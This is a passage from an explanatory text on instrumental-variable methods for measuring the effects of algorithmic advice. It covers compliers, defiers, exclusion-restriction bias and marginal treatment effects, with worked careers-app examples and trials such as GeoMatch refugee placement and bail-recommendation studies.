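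The standard errors probably understate the uncertainty in both estimates. The lottery assigned 16 districts, not 1,058 facilities, and other events in the five chosen districts that summer could have affected all their facilities together. The exclusion restriction is plausible, since patients and facility staff did not know about the system. But the chosen districts received whatever stock was left after the government supplied the others, and an unusually large or small remainder could have changed how much medicine patients got, regardless of how staff divided it.

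The percentages that Chung and colleagues report are also easy to misread. Their main analysis, which ignores how closely staff followed the recommendations, found that the system increased the medicine patients received by 19%. They report an increase of 37% for compliers. The underlying estimates are almost identical, at 0.116 and 0.115 standard deviations, so the percentages don't show that following the advice doubled the benefit.

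The 19% and 37% figures differ because the researchers converted standard deviations into percentages in different ways. They got the 19% by comparing average consumption with an estimate of consumption without the system. They got the 37% by calculating a percentage for each of 36 products and taking a simple average, which gives great weight to products that facilities use rarely and irregularly. An increase of 0.115 standard deviations is 13% for paracetamol tablets (a facility uses about 562 a month) but 109% for salbutamol inhalers (1.5 a month).

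## Whose effect the estimate describes

The careers company's estimate of 10 points is "local" because it covers only the 400 compliers. It leaves out always-followers and never-followers because the first group always takes the course and the second never does.

The records do limit what the course could be doing for these other users. Always-followers match 90% of the time with the course. Without it their match rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the effect on them lies between a loss of 10 points and a gain of 90. Never-followers match 30% of the time without the course, so it could lower their rate by 30 points or raise it by 70. The average effect on all 1,000 users is therefore at least

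0.2 × (−10) + 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × (−30) = −10 points

and at most

0.2 × 90 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 70 = 50 points.

The estimate for compliers would be the same anywhere in this range, even if the app were steering its always-followers and nobody else.

A different encouragement may also have different compliers. Suppose the company waives the course fee instead of sending a reminder. The same 400 people enrol, and so do 200 of the never-followers, who could not afford the course before. If the course raises those 200 people's match rate by 40 points, the average effect on the 600 compliers is (400 × 10 + 200 × 40)/600 = 20 points. This is twice the estimate from the reminder trial, although the course is the same and neither trial contains a mistake.

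### Describing compliers as a group

If there are no defiers, an analyst can recognise some users' types. Anyone who enrols without a reminder is an always-follower, and anyone who gets a reminder and still does not enrol is a never-follower. Individual compliers can't be recognised, because a reminded user who enrols might have done so anyway, and an unreminded user who does not enrol might have ignored a reminder too.

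Their share equals the first stage, 40%, and the analyst can work out their average traits by subtraction. Suppose the app asked users at sign-up whether they had a job, and 380 of the 1,000 did not have one.

| Group | Users | Unemployed on joining | Types in the group | Abadie's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminded, enrolled | 300 | 150 | Always-followers and compliers | 1 |
| Reminded, did not enrol | 200 | 40 | Never-followers | −1 |
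| Not reminded, enrolled | 100 | 70 | Always-followers | −1 |
| Not reminded, did not enrol | 400 | 120 | Compliers and never-followers | 1 |

Moritz Marbach and Dominik Hangartner (2020), in *Profiling Compliers and Noncompliers for Instrumental-Variable Analysis*, start from the two groups that contain a single type. Here, 70% of always-followers and 20% of never-followers were unemployed. The overall figure of 38% is an average across the three types, weighted by their shares, so if x is the figure for compliers,

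38% = 0.2 × 70% + 0.4 × x + 0.4 × 20%

and x is 40%.

Alberto Abadie had reached the same kind of answer in 2003 by giving each person a weight:

κ = 1 − F(1 − Z)/(1 − p) − (1 − F)Z/p

where p is the chance of getting a reminder. With p at one half, the weight is −1 for people whose type is visible and 1 for the others. Adding up the weights gives 300 + 400 − 200 − 100 = 400, the number of compliers. Doing the same for unemployed users gives 150 + 120 − 40 − 70 = 160, and 160/400 is again 40%. The method works because the 100 always-followers who enrolled without a reminder cancel the 100 hidden among the reminded users who enrolled, and never-followers cancel in the same way. Abadie's weights also cope with lotteries that give some kinds of people a better chance of a reminder than others.

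A profile like this helps an analyst judge how far the estimate might extend to other people. The app's compliers were unemployed about as often as its users in general, which is a slight reason to think the estimate might extend to those users. But compliers could differ from other users in something the app didn't record, such as how much they wanted a new career.

### Wanting advice and responding to it

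Extending the estimate would be easier if people's interest in advice were unrelated to how much it changes their choices. A trial of algorithmic advice on drug insurance suggests that people who don't seek advice would respond to it more than those who do. One might expect the opposite, since people may seek advice when it is likely to help them.

*How Do Humans Interact with Algorithms?* (Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale, 2019) studied older Californians choosing among 22 plans under Medicare, the American public insurance programme for people over 65. In late 2016 the researchers randomly assigned 1,185 patients of a large medical group to one of three versions of a website. Two versions listed each plan's official quality rating and what it would cost the patient, given their current medicines. One of these also scored every plan out of 100 and labelled the top three "recommended for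 you". The control version only linked to public sources of help.

People counted as following the advice if they logged in and used the tool, whichever plan they then chose. About 80% of those with access did so. In the control group, 28% of people switched plans, and access to the version with recommendations raised that share by 8 points. Dividing by the first stage of 81% gives an effect of 10 points among people who used the tool. A raw comparison of users with non-users gives 27 points. The other 17 points were due to selection, since the people who logged in were already more active shoppers.

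As in the Alibaba trial, nobody in the control group could use the tool, so the 10 points are the average effect on everyone who used it. Compliers could also be identified in this trial, which is unusual, because participants in all three groups got the same emails and found out which version they had only after logging in. The control participants who logged in were the ones who would have used the tool if given it. Bundorf and colleagues compared them directly with the people who used the tool and got the same estimates.

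But the researchers had invited 29,451 patients, and only 4% signed up. The 10-point estimate therefore describes about 3 in 100 people invited. To learn about the rest, they used a generalised random forest, a machine-learning method, to predict each invited person's response from ten traits, including age, neighbourhood income and use of online medical records. The predicted effect on switching plans was 3 to 4 points larger among people who had not signed up than among those who had. People who rarely or never used their online records had much larger predicted responses. Bundorf and colleagues suggest that these people may have found an online tool more trouble to use, or underestimated how much they could save.

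This evidence is suggestive at best. The trial was too small to rule out that the tool had the same effect on everyone. The predictions also assume that people who declined the invitation would have responded like participants with the same ten traits. A 74-year-old who hardly ever looks at medical records online but volunteers for a website trial may not be typical of people who hardly ever look at them.

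Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning advisers at random. The psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, of City St George's, University of London, did this in three investment experiments with more than 1,250 participants, which Antipov (2026) describes in *Ненавидите нейросети?*. Participants first said whether they would rather have advice from a human or an AI, and most chose the human. They then decided how much to invest, with real money at stake, saw a recommendation from their assigned adviser and could change the amount. The AI's recommendations influenced them about as much as the human's. In one experiment, participants who trusted AI less had a stronger preference for a human adviser, but the AI's advice did not influence them any less.

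An earlier poster by the same researchers, Musso's *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (2023), covers two experiments of this kind and explains the measure of influence, the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final investment − initial investment) / (recommended investment − initial investment)

The measure of advice-taking is 0 for someone who ignores the recommendation and 1 for someone who adopts it. The average in the first experiment, which had 138 participants, was 0.43. Participants slightly preferred human advisers, averaging 57 on a scale where 50 meant indifference and 100 a strong preference for a human. People with strong preferences took more of their preferred adviser's advice, a finding that Musso (2024) repeats in a conference abstract. The people who dislike AI most may therefore be slightly less influenced by it.

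*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) found an even wider gap between which adviser people choose and whose advice they follow. In its three experiments, with 1,176 participants, people followed ChatGPT's investment recommendations more often than a financial professional's. But when they were free to choose an adviser, most picked the professional.

Advice can even affect people who did not ask for it. *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants, who could answer hard questions or say "I don't know". Access to an AI's answers, which the researchers had arranged to be wrong, almost eliminated "I don't know" responses, whether participants requested the answers or simply saw them on the screen.

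These experiments concern what people choose or say, and the City St George's experiments did not test whether the investment advice was good. Even so, the findings make it risky to assume that never-followers would not be influenced by advice if they received it. If a careers app became compulsory, its effect on never-followers could be larger than its effect on compliers, and it could be harmful.

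### When a prompt puts people off

A pushy prompt can create defiers, because people sometimes respond to pressure by doing the opposite, which the psychologist Jack Brehm called *reactance* in 1966. Let π_C and π_D be the shares of compliers and defiers, and Δ_C and Δ_D the average effects of following on each. Defiers reduce the first stage as well as the intention-to-treat effect, so the ratio becomes

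(π_C · Δ_C − π_D · Δ_D) / (π_C − π_D)

which is the same as

Δ_C − {π_D / (π_C − π_D)} · (Δ_D − Δ_C)

The second version shows how far the ratio is from the true effect on compliers. The error is zero if following the advice has the same average effect on compliers and defiers. Otherwise, the error grows as the number of defiers approaches the number of compliers.

Suppose the careers app's reminder reads "Stop wasting your life and enrol today". Half of the 200 people who would have enrolled unprompted take offence and close the app. These 100 defiers would match 90% of the time with the course and 30% without it, a gain of 60 points. The 400 compliers still gain 10 points. Enrolment is 20% without the reminder and 50% with it, so the first stage is 30 points. The intention-to-treat effect is 0.4 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = −2 points, and dividing it by the first stage gives −2/30, or −6.7 points.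 The company would conclude that its course harms people's prospects, even though the course helps both compliers and defiers.

The enrolment figures alone can't show whether there are defiers, because 30% compliers and no defiers would produce the same rise from 20% to 50%. Researchers can partly check for defiers by calculating the first stage, the reminder's effect on enrolment, separately for groups who seem likely to take offence at it, such as users who have switched off notifications. If the reminder lowers enrolment in any such group, there must be defiers. If it raises enrolment in all of them, there may still be some defiers, outnumbered by compliers.

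It is hard to know how common this is. In the pension experiment, about 4% of participants moved their portfolios away from the recommendation after seeing it. They may have been reacting against the advice or just having second thoughts. The surest protection is a control group that has no access to the adviser, as in the Alibaba and drug insurance trials.

### Is an effect on compliers worth having?

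Some economists and epidemiologists doubt that the estimate is very useful, even when there are no defiers. One complaint is that the instrument determines which question gets answered. In *Instruments, Randomization, and Learning about Development* (2010), the economist Angus Deaton likens researchers to people who search where the light happens to fall and then declare that whatever they find is what they were looking for. The careers company's estimate was 10 points with reminders and 20 with fee waivers, but neither figure shows what the course would do for a typical user, or why it works.

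Imbens replied in *Better LATE Than Nothing* (2010), conceding that compliers are often not the group a researcher would have chosen. He argued that the data can support a credible answer for compliers, while an answer for everyone needs further assumptions that may be much less credible. Deaton's point seems right as a criticism of how people describe such estimates, but it is a weaker reason for not making them, because an analyst who reports 10 points "for users who enrol when reminded" is making no claim about anyone else.

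The epidemiologists Sonja Swanson and Miguel Hernán object in *Think Globally, Act Globally* (2014) that nobody can act on an effect for people they cannot identify. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug does not know if the patient is a complier. Swanson and Hernán prefer estimates for the whole population, even if they are only upper and lower limits, and they doubt that monotonicity holds in many medical studies. For the careers app, those limits were −10 and 50 points, too wide for the company to decide whether to make the course compulsory. The data may not support a more precise answer, and the 10-point estimate would not be enough to decide either. Imbens also favours reporting limits or extrapolations for the population, provided that they appear alongside the LATE and readers can see which assumptions each one needs.

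How much this objection matters depends on the decision. If the company is deciding whether to keep sending reminders, compliers are the people it cares about, but it needs only the intention-to-treat effect of 4 points, which does not depend on monotonicity or the exclusion restriction. The LATE is more useful to someone who wants to know whether the course has any effect on the people who take it, after removing selection bias. A clear effect on compliers would show that it has an effect on some of them.

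James Heckman and Sergio Urzua (2010), in *Comparing IV with Structural Models*, raise a different problem, that the effect depends on what compliers would do without the app's course. Some would take a rival course and others would stay in their present jobs. The LATE averages over both, so it could be small because the course is useless or because the rival course is just as good. Heckman and Urzua recommend modelling how people choose among all their options, which can separate these cases and predict the results of untried policies. The predictions depend on how accurate the model is, and a lottery does not guarantee its accuracy. As a cheap first step, the careers company could record what the non-followers did instead.

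### Marginal treatment effects

Heckman and Edward Vytlacil developed a middle course, building on work by Anders Björklund and Robert Moffitt from 1987. Imagine lining up all users from the most to the least willing to enrol, and let u be a user's position in the line, from 0 to 1. An encouragement moves the cut-off between those who enrol and those who don't further along the line. The *marginal treatment effect* is the average effect of following among people at one position:

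MTE(u) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | U = u]

If an encouragement raises the share who enrol from p₀ to p₁, its LATE is the average of these effects between the two cut-offs:

LATE = {1 / (p₁ − p₀)} × ∫ MTE(u) du, from p₀ to p₁

Vytlacil showed in 2002 that assuming such an ordering is equivalent to making the usual LATE assumptions, so for a single encouragement it adds no further assumptions.

In the careers app, always-followers occupy the line up to 0.2. The reminder moves the cut-off from 0.2 to 0.6, and the fee waiver moves it to 0.8. If the company randomly assigned some users to each offer, 80% of those with the waiver would enrol and 62% would match, compared with 60% and 54% of those with the reminder. Dividing the difference in match rates by the difference in enrolment rates gives (62 − 54)/(80 − 60) = 0.40. The course therefore raises the match rate by 40 percentage points among people who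 need a fee waiver to enrol, which the company could not learn from either offer alone. In this example, people who are harder to recruit gain more, as the predictions in the drug insurance trial also suggested.

This comparison also requires the assumption that everyone who responds to a reminder would respond to a waiver, but a forgetful user with plenty of money might not.

To say anything about users outside the range from 0.2 to 0.8, the analyst has to assume a shape for the curve. A straight line that averages 10 points between 0.2 and 0.6 and 40 points between 0.6 and 0.8 is

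MTE(u) = 100u − 30

in percentage points. It implies that the course lowers always-followers' match rate by 20 points on average. That is impossible, because 90% of them match with the course and no more than 100% could match without it. The true effect on them is a gain of 10 points, so the curve must bend somewhere, and many different bends would fit the same data. Randomly varying the size of a discount would let the company trace more of the curve, but it would still learn nothing about people who enrol at full price without a reminder.

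## Randomising the encouragement, the recommendation, or whether it is used

A reminder or a fee waiver changes how willing people are to act on the careers app's advice. The company could instead randomise the advice itself, by choosing at random whether to recommend "care work" or "bookkeeping" to a user. Or it could generate a recommendation for everyone as usual, but show it to a random half and only record it for the rest. These designs measure different effects on different people, even though each could be described as a trial of "the effect of AI advice".

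| What chance decides | Treatment | Compliers | What users still choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a user gets a reminder | Enrolling on the recommended course | Users who enrol only if reminded | Whether to enrol |
| Which field the app recommends | Taking one course instead of the other | Users who take whichever course the app recommends | Whether to accept the recommendation |
| Whether a user sees the recommendation | Taking the course the app picked, seen or unseen | Users who take that course only if they see the recommendation | Whether to go along with it, or to pick the same course unprompted |

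The pension experiment randomised the recommendation, while Spotify withheld recommendations in a small random share of cases. People still decide how to respond in all these designs, so comparing followers with non-followers within one randomised group brings back selection bias.

### Randomising what the adviser recommends

When a study randomises the recommendation, the match rate is not a useful outcome. Suppose 70% of users go into care work and 30% into bookkeeping, whatever the app recommends. Then 70% of users told "care work" would match their recommendation, compared with 30% of those told "bookkeeping", a difference of 40 points even though the recommendation had no effect. The study has to measure the same thing in both groups, such as whether the person works in care a year later.

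The analyst also needs to define the treatment carefully. Suppose 40% of users told "care work" take the care course, which raises their chance of working in care by 10 percentage points, and 40% of users told "bookkeeping" take the bookkeeping course, which lowers their chance of working in care by 10 points. Nobody takes a course the app did not recommend. The share working in care then differs between the two groups by 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 8 points. If the analyst treats this as a trial of the care course, the first stage is the 40-point difference in how many people take that course. Dividing 8 points by 0.4 gives an estimated effect of 20 points, which is twice the course's true effect.

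The exclusion restriction has failed because recommending bookkeeping also changed people's careers. If the same people would take either course, 20 points is the effect on them of taking the care course rather than the bookkeeping course. If they are different people, 20 points is not the average effect on any group. Adding a group that gets no recommendation solves the problem. Comparing that group with the users told "care work" gives 4/40, the correct 10 points.

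McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, include this third option in a general account of recommendations as instruments. The treatment is a manager's decision D to hire an applicant (1) or not (0), and the outcome is how well the hire turns out for the firm. The instrument is the recommendation R, which can be 1, 0 or ∅ (no recommendation). For each applicant the manager has three potential decisions, D(0), D(∅) and D(1), and their eight possible combinations fall into four types.

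| Response type | D(0), D(∅), D(1) | What the manager does |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 0, 0, 0 or 1, 1, 1 | Makes the same decision regardless |
| Comply | 0, 0, 1 or 0, 1, 1 | Does what the algorithm recommends |
| Defy | 1, 0, 0 or 1, 1, 0 | Does the opposite |
| Change | 1, 0, 1 or 0, 1, 0 | Reverses the unprompted decision whenever a recommendation arrives |

A monotonicity assumption, D(0) ≤ D(∅) ≤ D(1), rules out defying and changing, leaving only ignoring and complying. The same manager may ignore the recommendation for one applicant and comply with it for another.

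A recommendation changes a compliant manager's decision only if the manager would otherwise have decided the opposite. Comparing "hire" with no recommendation therefore measures the effect of hiring applicants whom managers would have turned down without a recommendation (0, 0, 1). Comparing "don't hire" with no recommendation measures the effect of hiring applicants whom they would have hired anyway (0, 1, 1). These are different sets of compliers, and hiring the second may well be much more profitable.

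Exclusion fails here if the recommendation changes how someone carries out a decision. For example, a manager who hires someone because an algorithm recommended them might put less effort into training them. McLaughlin and Spiess also point out that the response to a recommendation can depend on the whole rule that generates it. A recommendation to hire gives a manager little information if the algorithm recommends every candidate.

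They therefore randomised entire rules in an online hiring game. The 1,083 participants each judged 25 invented applicants. An applicant's quality depended on the job they wanted, which only the participant knew, and their personality type, which only the algorithm used. Participants without recommendations decided correctly 69.5% of the time. One rule gave the algorithm's best guess about each personality type, and participants who had it scored 76.2%, about what the algorithm would have scored alone. Another rule left engineers out of its calculations, because participants knew that every engineer was good and could judge them unaided. This raised the score to 81.6%.

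Participants overrode 25.6% of the more helpful rule's recommendations, compared with 19.7% of the best-guess rule's. Many of these overrides were correct, such as hiring an engineer whom the algorithm had rejected. How often people follow an adviser is therefore a poor guide to how much it helps them. The scores are intention-to-treat results for each rule. Participants had a chart of all the applicants and an explanation of the rule, which few managers would have.

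A firm might want to combine the rules by using whichever recommendation worked best in the experiment for each kind of applicant. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this is the best such combination if managers respond to a recommendation the same way whichever rule produced it. But their own argument about rules is a reason to doubt that managers would do so.

### Why ordinary recommendations are not random

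Without an experiment, the app's everyday recommendations are not a valid instrument if they depend on traits that also affect which field people choose. Suppose half of 1,000 users have looked after a relative, and the app recommends care work to 90% of them and to 10% of the others. It recommends bookkeeping to everyone else. Of those with caring experience, 70% go into care work, compared with 30% of the rest, and the recommendations don't affect anyone's choice. Among the 500 users recommended care work, 315 + 15 = 330 go into it. Among the 500 recommended bookkeeping, 35 + 135 = 170 go into care work. The app appears to have raised the share by 32 percentage points, but the difference arises because it mostly recommended care work to the people most likely to choose it. Among users with caring experience, the share is 70% whichever field the app recommends.

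Narita and Yata (2021), in *Algorithm is Experiment*, set out when such recommendations can serve as an instrument. An algorithm uses only its inputs, X, so among people with identical inputs its recommendation Z is unrelated to anything else about them:

Z ⊥ {F(0), F(1), Y(0), Y(1)} given X

The exclusion restriction still has to hold, and recommendations still have to vary among similar people. Narita and Yata prove that the LATE at a given value of X can be identified from the data only if the chance of a recommendation, averaged over people with almost the same inputs, is strictly between 0 and 1. If the app always recommended care work to people with caring experience, there would be nobody with that experience who didn't get the recommendation to compare them with. A rule with a sharp cut-off leaves usable variation only among people just above and just below the cut-off.

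They apply their method to the American government's pandemic relief funding for hospitals, which went to those that qualified under a formula. In a plain regression, each extra $1 million was associated with 5.58 more COVID patients in hospital. Using eligibility as an instrument without adjustment gave 3.25 more. After the researchers controlled for each hospital's chance of being eligible, the estimates ranged from 1.03 to 4.08 fewer, and they concluded that the money had little effect. The formula had presumably selected hospitals that were going to have more patients anyway.

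This method requires the analyst to know all the inputs and be able to rerun the algorithm. That is feasible for a funding formula but harder for a chatbot, whose inputs include everything the user has typed. Chatbot replies are usually partly random, so an analyst with the full record could rerun each conversation many times and estimate how often it leads to each recommendation.

A prediction that people see raises the same difficulty. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, try to work out what would happen to a person with features x who received a prediction ŷ:

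E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

Here "do" means that someone sets the prediction instead of leaving the model to calculate it from x. They prove that if the model is a fixed formula, one cannot work out this quantity from data collected while the model was in use without further assumptions. Suppose a person's earnings equal 2x + 3ŷ, where x is a test score, and the model always predicts ŷ = x. Recorded earnings would then equal 5x, just as they would if the score contributed 5x and the prediction contributed nothing.

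Adding random noise to the predictions removes the ambiguity, because people with the same score then receive different predictions. In simulations based on census data, a small amount of noise was enough. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also describe an alternative to noise for models that only tell people they are "likely" or "unlikely" to succeed, which is to compare people on either side of the cut-off. Applying the result to people far from the cut-off requires assuming that the prediction's effect does not depend on their features.

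The other way works when the model is more complicated than the process it predicts. If ŷ = x + x², earnings are 2x + 3(x + x²) = 5x + 3x², and the coefficient on x² gives the prediction's effect, 3. But this depends on knowing that the score's direct effect is a straight line. If the direct effect were 5x + 3x² and the prediction had no effect, the records would be identical. Adding noise is therefore much safer when a company can do it.

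All three methods require records of the predictions people received, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say few public datasets include. The methods also assume that one person's prediction does not affect anyone else.

### Keeping random recommendations worth following

People have little reason to follow advice they know is random. If nobody follows it, the first stage is zero and the experiment fails. *Incentivizing Compliance with Algorithmic Instruments* (Ngo, Stapleton and colleagues, 2021) proposes hiding a few random recommendations among ones based on evidence.

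In their model, a planner advises one person after another on whether to take a treatment. Everyone knows how the planner chooses recommendations, but only the planner sees earlier results. At first the planner makes no recommendations and compares the outcomes of keen people, who take the treatment, with those of reluctant people, who don't. The difference in outcomes includes selection bias, so the planner treats it as evidence for the treatment only if it is too large for selection and chance to explain.

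If the gap is that large, the planner recommends the treatment to everyone who comes next. If not, the planner recommends it to a small random share, ρ, and advises the others against it. A reluctant person who is told to take the treatment cannot tell which of these has happened. Let μ be the effect that this person expected beforehand, which is negative, and P the probability that he or she gave to such a large gap. Following the recommendation is worthwhile if

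ρ ≤ P / (P − 4μ)

For someone who expected a loss of 0.2 and put the chance of strong evidence at 1%, the limit is 0.01/0.81, or about 1.2%. The random recommendations are the instrument, and the compliers are reluctant people who take the treatment because the planner recommends it.

Learning this way is slow. In the simulations ρ was usually between 0.1% and 0.8%. Where the true effect was 0.5, a plain regression stayed wrong by about 0.1 however much data it had. The instrumental estimate kept improving but needed a long run to become accurate. Once the planner has a rough estimate, Ngo and colleagues switch to a faster method, recommending the treatment to one person and advising the next against it until one option is clearly better. People follow these recommendations because the planner may already have found the better option, and they can't tell whether it has. As the estimate improves,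 more kinds of people become willing to follow the recommendations.

The model assumes that the treatment has the same effect on everyone. If the effect varied, the estimate could change as new kinds of people became compliers, even if the treatment stayed the same. The model also assumes that people understand the planner's method and draw the correct conclusions from it, which Ngo and colleagues concede is somewhat unrealistic. They also acknowledge that withholding earlier results from people to change their behaviour may be manipulative, and that in medicine the random recommendations could expose some patients to harm for the benefit of others.

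### Withholding the recommendation

An experimenter can randomise whether people see the adviser's real recommendation, so that nobody is given random advice. A *withheld recommendation* is one that the adviser generates and the experimenter records, but the person never sees. The experimenter can use these to measure how often people do what the adviser recommends without being told, which helps to separate the adviser's ability to predict what people will do from its influence on them.

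Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues used this design in Dane County, Wisconsin (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2024). At a first hearing, a judge decides whether an arrested person must deposit cash bail or can sign a bond without a deposit. A scoring system produced a recommendation for every case, but the judge saw it only in a randomly chosen subset.

The judge agreed with 75.5% of the displayed recommendations and 69.9% of the withheld ones, so the judge would probably have agreed with most of the displayed ones anyway. If seeing a recommendation never made the judge decide against it, displaying it changed the decision in only about 6% of cases. Nor did it make the judge more accurate in requiring cash bail from the people who would otherwise miss court or commit a new crime.

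Exclusion would fail if a judge told someone that the system had rated them a risk and this changed that person's behaviour. The judge also knew which cases came with a recommendation.

### The GeoMatch trial

Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, concealed even that. Switzerland's migration authority assigns refugees to one of 26 cantons, usually without considering their preferences. An algorithm called GeoMatch predicts how much each refugee would work in each canton, using traits such as age, nationality and native language, and recommends a canton. A placement officer, not the refugee, can override the recommendation.

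Between January 2020 and June 2023, the authority randomly assigned cases, each a single refugee or a family, to a treatment or control group. The main analysis covers 2,000 of them. Officers saw GeoMatch's recommendation for treatment cases and, for control cases, a canton drawn at random from the available places, which approximated the usual procedure. The screen looked the same for both groups, and neither officers nor refugees knew where a recommendation had come from. Officers followed the displayed recommendation in 96.5% of treatment cases and 97.3% of control cases, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

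The two groups had separate but identical quotas for cantons and nationalities, so refugees in one group could not take places from the other. Any gain from GeoMatch had to come from matching refugees to cantons better, not from sending more people to cantons with plenty of jobs.

For each control case, the researchers also determined which canton GeoMatch would have recommended, without showing it to the officer. They could then define the treatment the same way for both groups, as placement in GeoMatch's canton. The instrument is which group a case was in, and a complier is a case that goes to GeoMatch's canton only if the officer sees the recommendation. Some control cases went there anyway, mostly because the random draw picked it. The researchers measured placement in three ways, two of which allow for refugees who later moved.

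| Measure of placement | Control group | Treatment group | First stage | LATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First placed in GeoMatch's canton | 8.5% | 96.5% | 88.2 points | 2.49 points |
| Placed there and stayed for at least half of three years | 8.2% | 93.1% | 85.1 points | 2.58 points |
| Share of the three years spent there | 8.4% | 94.4% | 86.2 points | 2.55 points |

The first stages adjust for refugees' traits, so they can differ slightly from the simple subtraction. The effects in this table are on the share of months adults worked in their first three years, the outcome the researchers chose in advance. The next table gives the main results using first placement, with 95% intervals in brackets.

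| Outcome | Control group | Intention-to-treat effect | LATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months worked, all cases | 22.3% | 2.19 points (0.05 to 4.33) | 2.49 points (0.05 to 4.93) |
| Months worked, cases placed in 2022 and 2023 | 22.3% | 3.90 points (1.11 to 6.68) | 4.59 points (1.35 to 7.82) |
| Any adult in work after 36 months, all cases | 47.7% | 5.2 points (1.1 to 9.2) | 6.0 points (1.4 to 10.6) |

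The main result only just excludes zero. The researchers attribute the stronger results for later arrivals to the pandemic, because GeoMatch was trained on earlier data that were a poor guide to the job market of 2020 and 2021. That is plausible, but they had not planned the comparison in advance, and the difference between the two periods is statistically significant only after adjusting for refugees' traits (p = 0.039, against 0.070 without adjustment).

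The LATE leaves out non-compliers, but this matters much less here than in the careers app because nearly nine in ten cases were compliers. But the estimate compares GeoMatch with a random draw within quotas, and an officer who interviewed each family might have done better than the draw.

An officer's override can still violate the exclusion restriction. Suppose GeoMatch recommends canton A for a family, but the officer sends them to canton B. In the control group, the same family would have gone to canton C. They don't go to canton A in either case, so they count as never-followers, whose outcomes should not depend on the lottery. But the lottery moved them from C to B, where jobs may be easier or harder to find. As with the two courses, the treatment has more than two versions, and a yes-or-no measure records B and C as the same.

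If this happened in 3% of cases, and those refugees worked 10 percentage points more of the time in B than in C, it would add 0.3 points to the intention-to-treat effect and 0.3/0.88 = 0.34 points to the LATE, about a seventh of the estimate. The true bias is probably smaller. Bansak and colleagues found that officers often overrode a recommendation because a family had relatives in a particular canton or needed medical care there, and such a family would probably have gone there whichever group it was in. The researchers kept the intention-to-treat effect as their main result because it includes the results of overrides in the effect of giving officers GeoMatch's recommendations.

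## How encouragement can change outcomes without changing who follows

When a placement officer overrides GeoMatch, the lottery can still change where a family ends up, even though the family counts as a never-follower in both groups. Encouragement can also affect people in many other ways that don't appear in a record of who followed. The estimate for compliers then includes effects that weren't caused by following the advice.

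### What the exclusion restriction requires

The exclusion restriction, Y(0, f) = Y(1, f), means that a reminder makes no difference to a user's outcome while following status f stays the same. *Biased Encouragements and Heterogeneous Effects in an Instrumental Variable Study* (2019), which uses surgeons' tendency to operate as an instrument, states the condition in terms of how each person responds:

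if F(0) = F(1), then Y(0, F(0)) = Y(1, F(1))

The reminder must not change the outcomes of always-followers and never-followers, the people who would make the same choice with or without it. Jones (2015), in *The Economics of Exclusion Restrictions in IV Models*, uses simple examples to show that this assumption is likely to fail in some common settings. A fee waiver, for instance, saves always-followers money they would have spent on the course, and they might spend it on travelling to interviews.

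Randomly assigning the reminder does not guarantee that it affects outcomes only by changing who follows the advice. The two conditions are easy to confuse because researchers often combine them in one line of notation. *Instrument-based estimation with binarised treatments* (Andresen and Huber, 2021) does this before separating them in a footnote. Suppose the careers app uses a fair lottery to decide who gets the reminder, but the reminder comes with a voucher for interview clothes. The two groups were alike before the lottery, yet people who would ignore the advice with or without a reminder may still find more jobs if they get the voucher.

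*Testability of Instrumental Variables in Additive Nonlinear, Non-Constant Effects Models* (2024) gives an algebraic example. A random instrument Z changes the amount of a treatment X, and a hidden trait U affects both X and the outcome Y:

X = exp(Z) + ρU + noise

Y = βX + νZ + κU + noise

The treatment effect is β, and the instrument's direct effect on the outcome is νZ. The instrumental estimate converges to β + 0.61ν, so collecting more data does not remove the error of 0.61ν. The hidden trait does not contribute to this error because Z is randomised. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) derives a more general formula, in which direct effects and failures of random assignment are separate sources of bias.

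### How a direct effect becomes bias

Let δ_A, δ_C and δ_N be the reminder's average direct effects on always-followers, compliers and never-followers, meaning the changes it causes while their following stays the same. For always-followers this is the average of Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1), and for never-followers the average of Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0). A reminder changes a complier's outcome in both ways at once:

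Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = {Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)} + {Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)}

The first bracket is the effect of following, which averages Δ_C among compliers, and the second is the direct effect, which averages δ_C. Weighting each type by its share of the users gives the intention-to-treat effect:

π_C · Δ_C + π_A · δ_A + π_C · δ_C + π_N · δ_N

Dividing by the first stage, π_C, gives

estimate = Δ_C + (π_A · δ_A + π_C · δ_C + π_N · δ_N) / π_C

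Every term after Δ_C is bias. The calculation weights each direct effect by the number of people it affects, then divides the total by the share of compliers, as if the compliers had produced all of it.

Suppose the careers app's reminder also raises never-followers' match rate from 30% to 35%. The 200 reminded never-followers now produce 70 matches instead of 60, so the match rate among all reminded users is 280/500, or 56%, compared with 50% among the rest. The estimate is 6/0.4 = 15 points, although following the advice still raises compliers' match rate by only 10 points. If the reminder also raised always-followers' match rate from 90% to 95%, the estimate would be 17.5 points. A reminder can also bias the estimate downward. If it annoyed never-followers enough to lower their match rate from 30% to 20%, the estimate would be zero.

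When nobody can follow without encouragement, there are no always-followers, and the bias from non-followers is the direct effect of encouragement on their outcomes multiplied by the ratio of non-followers to followers. *Noncompliance in randomized control trials without exclusion restrictions* (2019) points out that this bias is smaller than the direct effect if more than half of the people offered a treatment take it up. If only 10% take it up, the bias is nine times the direct effect.

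*Improving instrumental variable estimators with post-stratification* (2023) simulates a trial in which 85% of people are not compliers. The treatment's effect on compliers is 0.5 standard deviations, and assignment has a direct effect of 0.2 on everyone else. The formula above would give an estimate of 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.85/0.15 = 1.63, more than three times the true effect.

### Ways for encouragement to bypass following

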